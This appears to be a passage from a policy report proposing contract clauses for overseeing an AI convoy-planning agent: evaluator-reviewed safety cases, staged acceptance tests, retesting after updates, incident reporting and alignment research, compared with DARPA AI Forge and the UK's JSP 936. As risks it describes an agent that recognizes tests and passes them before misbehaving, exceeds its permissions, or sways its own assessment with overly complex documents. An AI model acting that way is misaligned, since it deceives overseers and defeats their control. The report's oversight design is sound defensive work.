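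A clause that required an "aligned" model would be almost impossible to enforce, because there is no accepted measure of alignment. This clause requires a rate of specific actions, which the evaluator can check against logs, and an argument about unobserved behavior, which takes judgment to assess. Reviewers may disagree about the argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that finding objective criteria for accepting such cases was an unsolved problem. The Army could have the evaluator and the operational test office review the case separately, and name an official to decide if they disagree.

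That official should have to show that they understand the safety case. Barrett and colleagues designed tests in which a decision-maker has to explain a safety case, challenge it and predict what would happen if something changed, but haven't yet tried them on anyone. They also warn that an AI agent could influence its own assessment, for instance by producing documents too complex for anyone to understand. The Army could require the developer to disclose which parts of the case an AI wrote.

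If the case is late or incomplete, the Army withholds the payment for it. The Army pays for a complete case even if its conclusion is unfavorable, because otherwise the developer would have a reason to leave out its doubts. If the developer hides a failure, the Army may end the agreement.

### Acceptance tests: authority in steps

> A planner must approve every order until the agent passes the evaluator's test. The test must consist of 3,000 different supply problems that the company has not seen, with chances for the agent to exceed its permissions. The agent passes if the evaluator finds no unauthorized action. It may then send orders on its own at one base for 90 days.

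If 3,000 independent trials produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The evaluator runs the tests and keeps full logs, and the operational test office checks the results. If the agent fails, it can still propose schedules but can't send them, so the Army doesn't need to go to court to protect itself.

An agent that recognized the problems as tests could pass all 3,000 and then misbehave. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda that the agency wrote with civilian partners, acknowledges this difficulty and calls for tests that suddenly change the agent's surroundings and probe it for deception. These methods are still research goals. For now, the Army should treat a pass as permission for a small step and keep controls that would work even if the test result meant nothing. For example, ordinary software could block any order for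 a truck that a hospital had reserved.

Those controls would also provide evidence about the tests. Suppose the agent never tried to take a reserved truck in 3,000 test problems, but the software blocked 12 attempts in the agent's first month of real work. The evaluator would know that the tests had been a poor guide, and the Army could withdraw the agent's authority before a hospital lost any trucks.

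The buyer may also waive the tests. A commander might want the convoys moving, and the developer wants the production contract, so neither has much reason to insist on them. The agreement could limit each waiver to 30 days and require a written reason from an official outside the program, with a copy to the congressional defense committees. However, the buyer and developer could remove these limits by amending the agreement, and only a law or a standing regulation would prevent that.

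### Continuing duties: changes and incidents

> The company will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions, tools or filters, and will keep the accepted version available for 12 months. A changed version may not send orders until the evaluator has retested it. The company will report any unauthorized action by the model within 72 hours of discovering it, including actions in the company's own laboratories.

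RobotCorp's safety case had a similar rule. Its claim was valid for three months, and upgrading from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would have suspended the agent's permission to add code to RobotCorp's products until the company checked it again.

Full retests after every update could take longer than the updates. CSIS proposes a fast route for routine changes, such as retraining on recent data for the same task, and a full review for material ones. This would suit software that recognizes vehicles in photographs, but it is much harder to tell in advance which changes to a general-purpose model are routine. The evaluator could instead give the old and new versions the same 500 problems and look for differences in how they treat permissions. DARPA calls this "diff testing" and lists it as a subject for research. Even if the new version passes all 500 problems, its failure rate could still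 be about 0.6%, so it should start with less authority than the old one.

For incidents, the evidence is a report with the relevant logs. The evaluator also checks a random sample of the Army's logs each month for anything the developer missed. Bills in Congress would set comparable deadlines, but a developer might still fear that every report will cost it money. The Army could keep paying for up to 30 days while an agent is suspended if the developer reported the problem itself, and stop paying immediately if the evaluator found it first.

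### Research: a share of the money actually committed

> The Army will reserve 5% of each sum it obligates, and no less than $750,000 in total, for research into why the agent exceeds its permissions and whether it behaves differently when unobserved. The researchers may publish their general findings after a security review of no more than 60 days.

Setting the research budget as a share of obligated money would tie it to funds the Army had committed, but the budget would be very small at first. Five percent of the $2 million obligated at signing is only $100,000, while 5% of the $200 million ceiling is $10 million. But if the Army stopped at $2 million, the other $9.9 million for research would never arrive, so researchers couldn't hire staff based on the ceiling. If the clause made the developer spend $10 million regardless, the research would cost five times what the developer had received,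 and the developer would surely refuse to sign.

AI Forge gives a rough idea of what such research costs. The program will pay $750,000 to $3 million per project, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026). Granted AI, a site about research funding, describes these as one-year projects.

| Obligated by the Army | 5% for research | Compared with an AI Forge project |
|---:|---:|---|
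| $2 million | $100,000 | 13% of the smallest |
| $15 million | $750,000 | The smallest |
| $60 million | $3 million | The largest |
| $200 million | $10 million | More than three of the largest |

The $750,000 minimum would pay for one small project even if the Army bought nothing else. The Army would have to obligate that money at signing, on a separate line, so that a program manager short of funds couldn't quietly spend it on features.

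The researchers deliver their data, their code and a report that includes failed experiments, and a panel of outside scientists reviews the work. The Army may not withhold payment because a result is unwelcome, but if the researchers don't do the research, it withholds the next installment and can give the money to another team.

The right to publish lets other customers, such as a bank that uses the same model, learn from the findings. The Army could remove the names of bases and delay details of a weakness that an enemy could exploit, but if it missed the 60-day deadline, the general finding would be published. Participants in AI Forge are also expected to share intellectual property, preferably under open-source licenses, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. This doesn't necessarily give a researcher the right to publish a finding that embarrasses a company.

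### DARPA and the AI Action Plan

The government has already decided to fund some of this research outside its purchasing contracts. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a program under DARPA "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability research is meant to explain why a model acts as it does, control research to keep AI systems to what people intend, and robustness research to make them withstand attack. In response, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge in June 2026, with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

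The program has 15 research challenges, which draw on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies. Several are clearly about alignment. One is to prevent goal misgeneralization, in which something a model learned in training goes badly wrong in a new situation. The convoy-planning agent might have learned to be punctual in exercises where every truck was available, and then treated a hospital's trucks as available too. Another is to contain agents whose aims may differ from their operators'.

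DARPA says industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. That is also the best argument for a contract clause that pays for this research. The agency's report gives no total budget. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes.

AI Forge relies on universities, which get access to frontier models and computing power. DARPA hopes that companies will then invest in the same research, but the published plan doesn't oblige them to change any model they sell. The Army could use its agreement to apply the research to the models it buys. If an AI Forge team developed a test that agents found hard to recognize as a test, the Army could add it to the acceptance clause at the next amendment.

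DARPA's CLARA program aims to build high-assurance AI by combining systems that learn from data with explicit rules. Such a system might learn to predict road delays but follow a fixed rule about hospital trucks. The suggested uses include supply chains, and DARPA pays by milestone for demonstrations and reports, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. These payment terms suggest the Army could pay for its own research task the same way. Proposals were due in April 2026, so results probably won't come soon.

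### What Britain already requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers many of the same topics as the hypothetical agreement. It applies to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defense need. It lists logistics planning as an example, so it would cover the convoy-planning agent. It exempts common office tools where the risk is low.

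| Hypothetical clause | Nearest rule in JSP 936 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Suppliers must demonstrate their competence, and large projects should have independent ethics assurance | A right of access to the supplier's model |
| Safety case | Safety cases must include risks particular to AI | A duty on every supplier to write one |
| Acceptance tests | Tests must cover unusual conditions and inputs outside the intended use | Models that recognize a test |
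| Notice and retesting | After an update, staff must test both old and new behavior | A notice period for suppliers |
| Incident reports | Staff must withdraw an AI system that behaves outside acceptable bounds | Reports from the supplier's laboratories |
| Research | None | Money and a right to publish |

JSP 936 is stricter than the hypothetical agreement in one respect. It states that "AI must not be adopted" where too much uncertainty remains about whether a system will behave as intended. The most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or to ministers for approval.

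But the directive gives duties to the ministry's staff, who must pass them on to suppliers. Staff may depart from a requirement they can't meet if they assess the extra risk, and a cover note describes the whole document as an "aiming point or ideal end state". CSIS found that the duties to monitor AI and recheck it after changes had not become concrete contract terms. Britain's standard contract conditions on intellectual property were also written before model weights and training data were things a buyer might need.

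Putting JSP 936 into practice has been slow. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the first year of work by the senior officers each defense organization had to appoint for responsible AI. The AI Model Arena, a test system, opened in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. It is used to test models in realistic missions, but CSIS says it still lacks permanent status. Cockburn and Farrow conclude in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) that the directive needs better methods, guidance and organization before it will work in practice. The directive comes with no budget. Britain is putting £11 million into an innovation fund for AI assurance and £10.5 million into a measurement center, but both are civilian.

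### How quickly each route works

Adding a new DFARS clause can take years. GAO found in 2019 that the Pentagon took up to a year on average to implement 180 acquisition provisions from defense laws, and that some took more than two years. The 180 provisions included some that needed only new guidance. The time needed to issue actual DFARS rules varies widely (Federal Register, 2025; Federal Register, 2022; GAO, *Department of Defense, Defense Acquisition Regulation Systems*, 2024; Congress.wiki, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, 2026).

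| Subject of the DFARS rule | Defense law | Time from law to final rule |
|---|---|---:|
| Fees for architects and engineers | Fiscal 2024 | Under 7 months |
| Greenhouse gas disclosure | Fiscal 2024 | 2 years 4 months |
| Explanations for losing bidders | Fiscal 2018 | 4 years 3 months |
| Restrictions on proprietary data | Fiscal 2012 | 13 years |

The fastest rule mainly changed a percentage. A clause on safety cases or evaluator access would be far more complicated and would probably take years.

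The parties to a prototype agreement can negotiate new terms within days. OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and by March 2 it had agreed with the Pentagon on extra language about surveillance, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Making that language binding may have taken longer, since SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report on March 3 that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision.

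The new text, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published, says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". It is unclear whether this covers an agent that collects information about Americans while doing another job. Changing a contract in a few days leaves little time to find such gaps, and the parties could remove good wording just as quickly.

Frontier models change faster than regulations but more slowly than the quickest contract amendments. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. If the Pentagon took a year to write a clause, a developer releasing a version every one to three months would release four to twelve in that time. A DFARS clause that named a particular benchmark could be out of date before it took effect.

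Duties that shouldn't depend on a particular model, such as evaluator access, incident reports and public reasons for a waiver, could go in the DFARS or in a law that also covered other transaction agreements. Each agreement would have an annex with the current tests and pass marks, which officials could revise as models changed.

Even then, the evaluator couldn't fully test a new version every month. The Army would probably accept one or two a year and use the older one in the meantime, so the hypothetical agreement requires the developer to keep the older one available for 12 months. That pace conflicts with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for new frontier models within 30 days of release. The Army could meet the 30-day target and still complete the testing by giving planners the new version on day 30 and allowing it to propose schedules, but not send orders, until the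 evaluator had finished.
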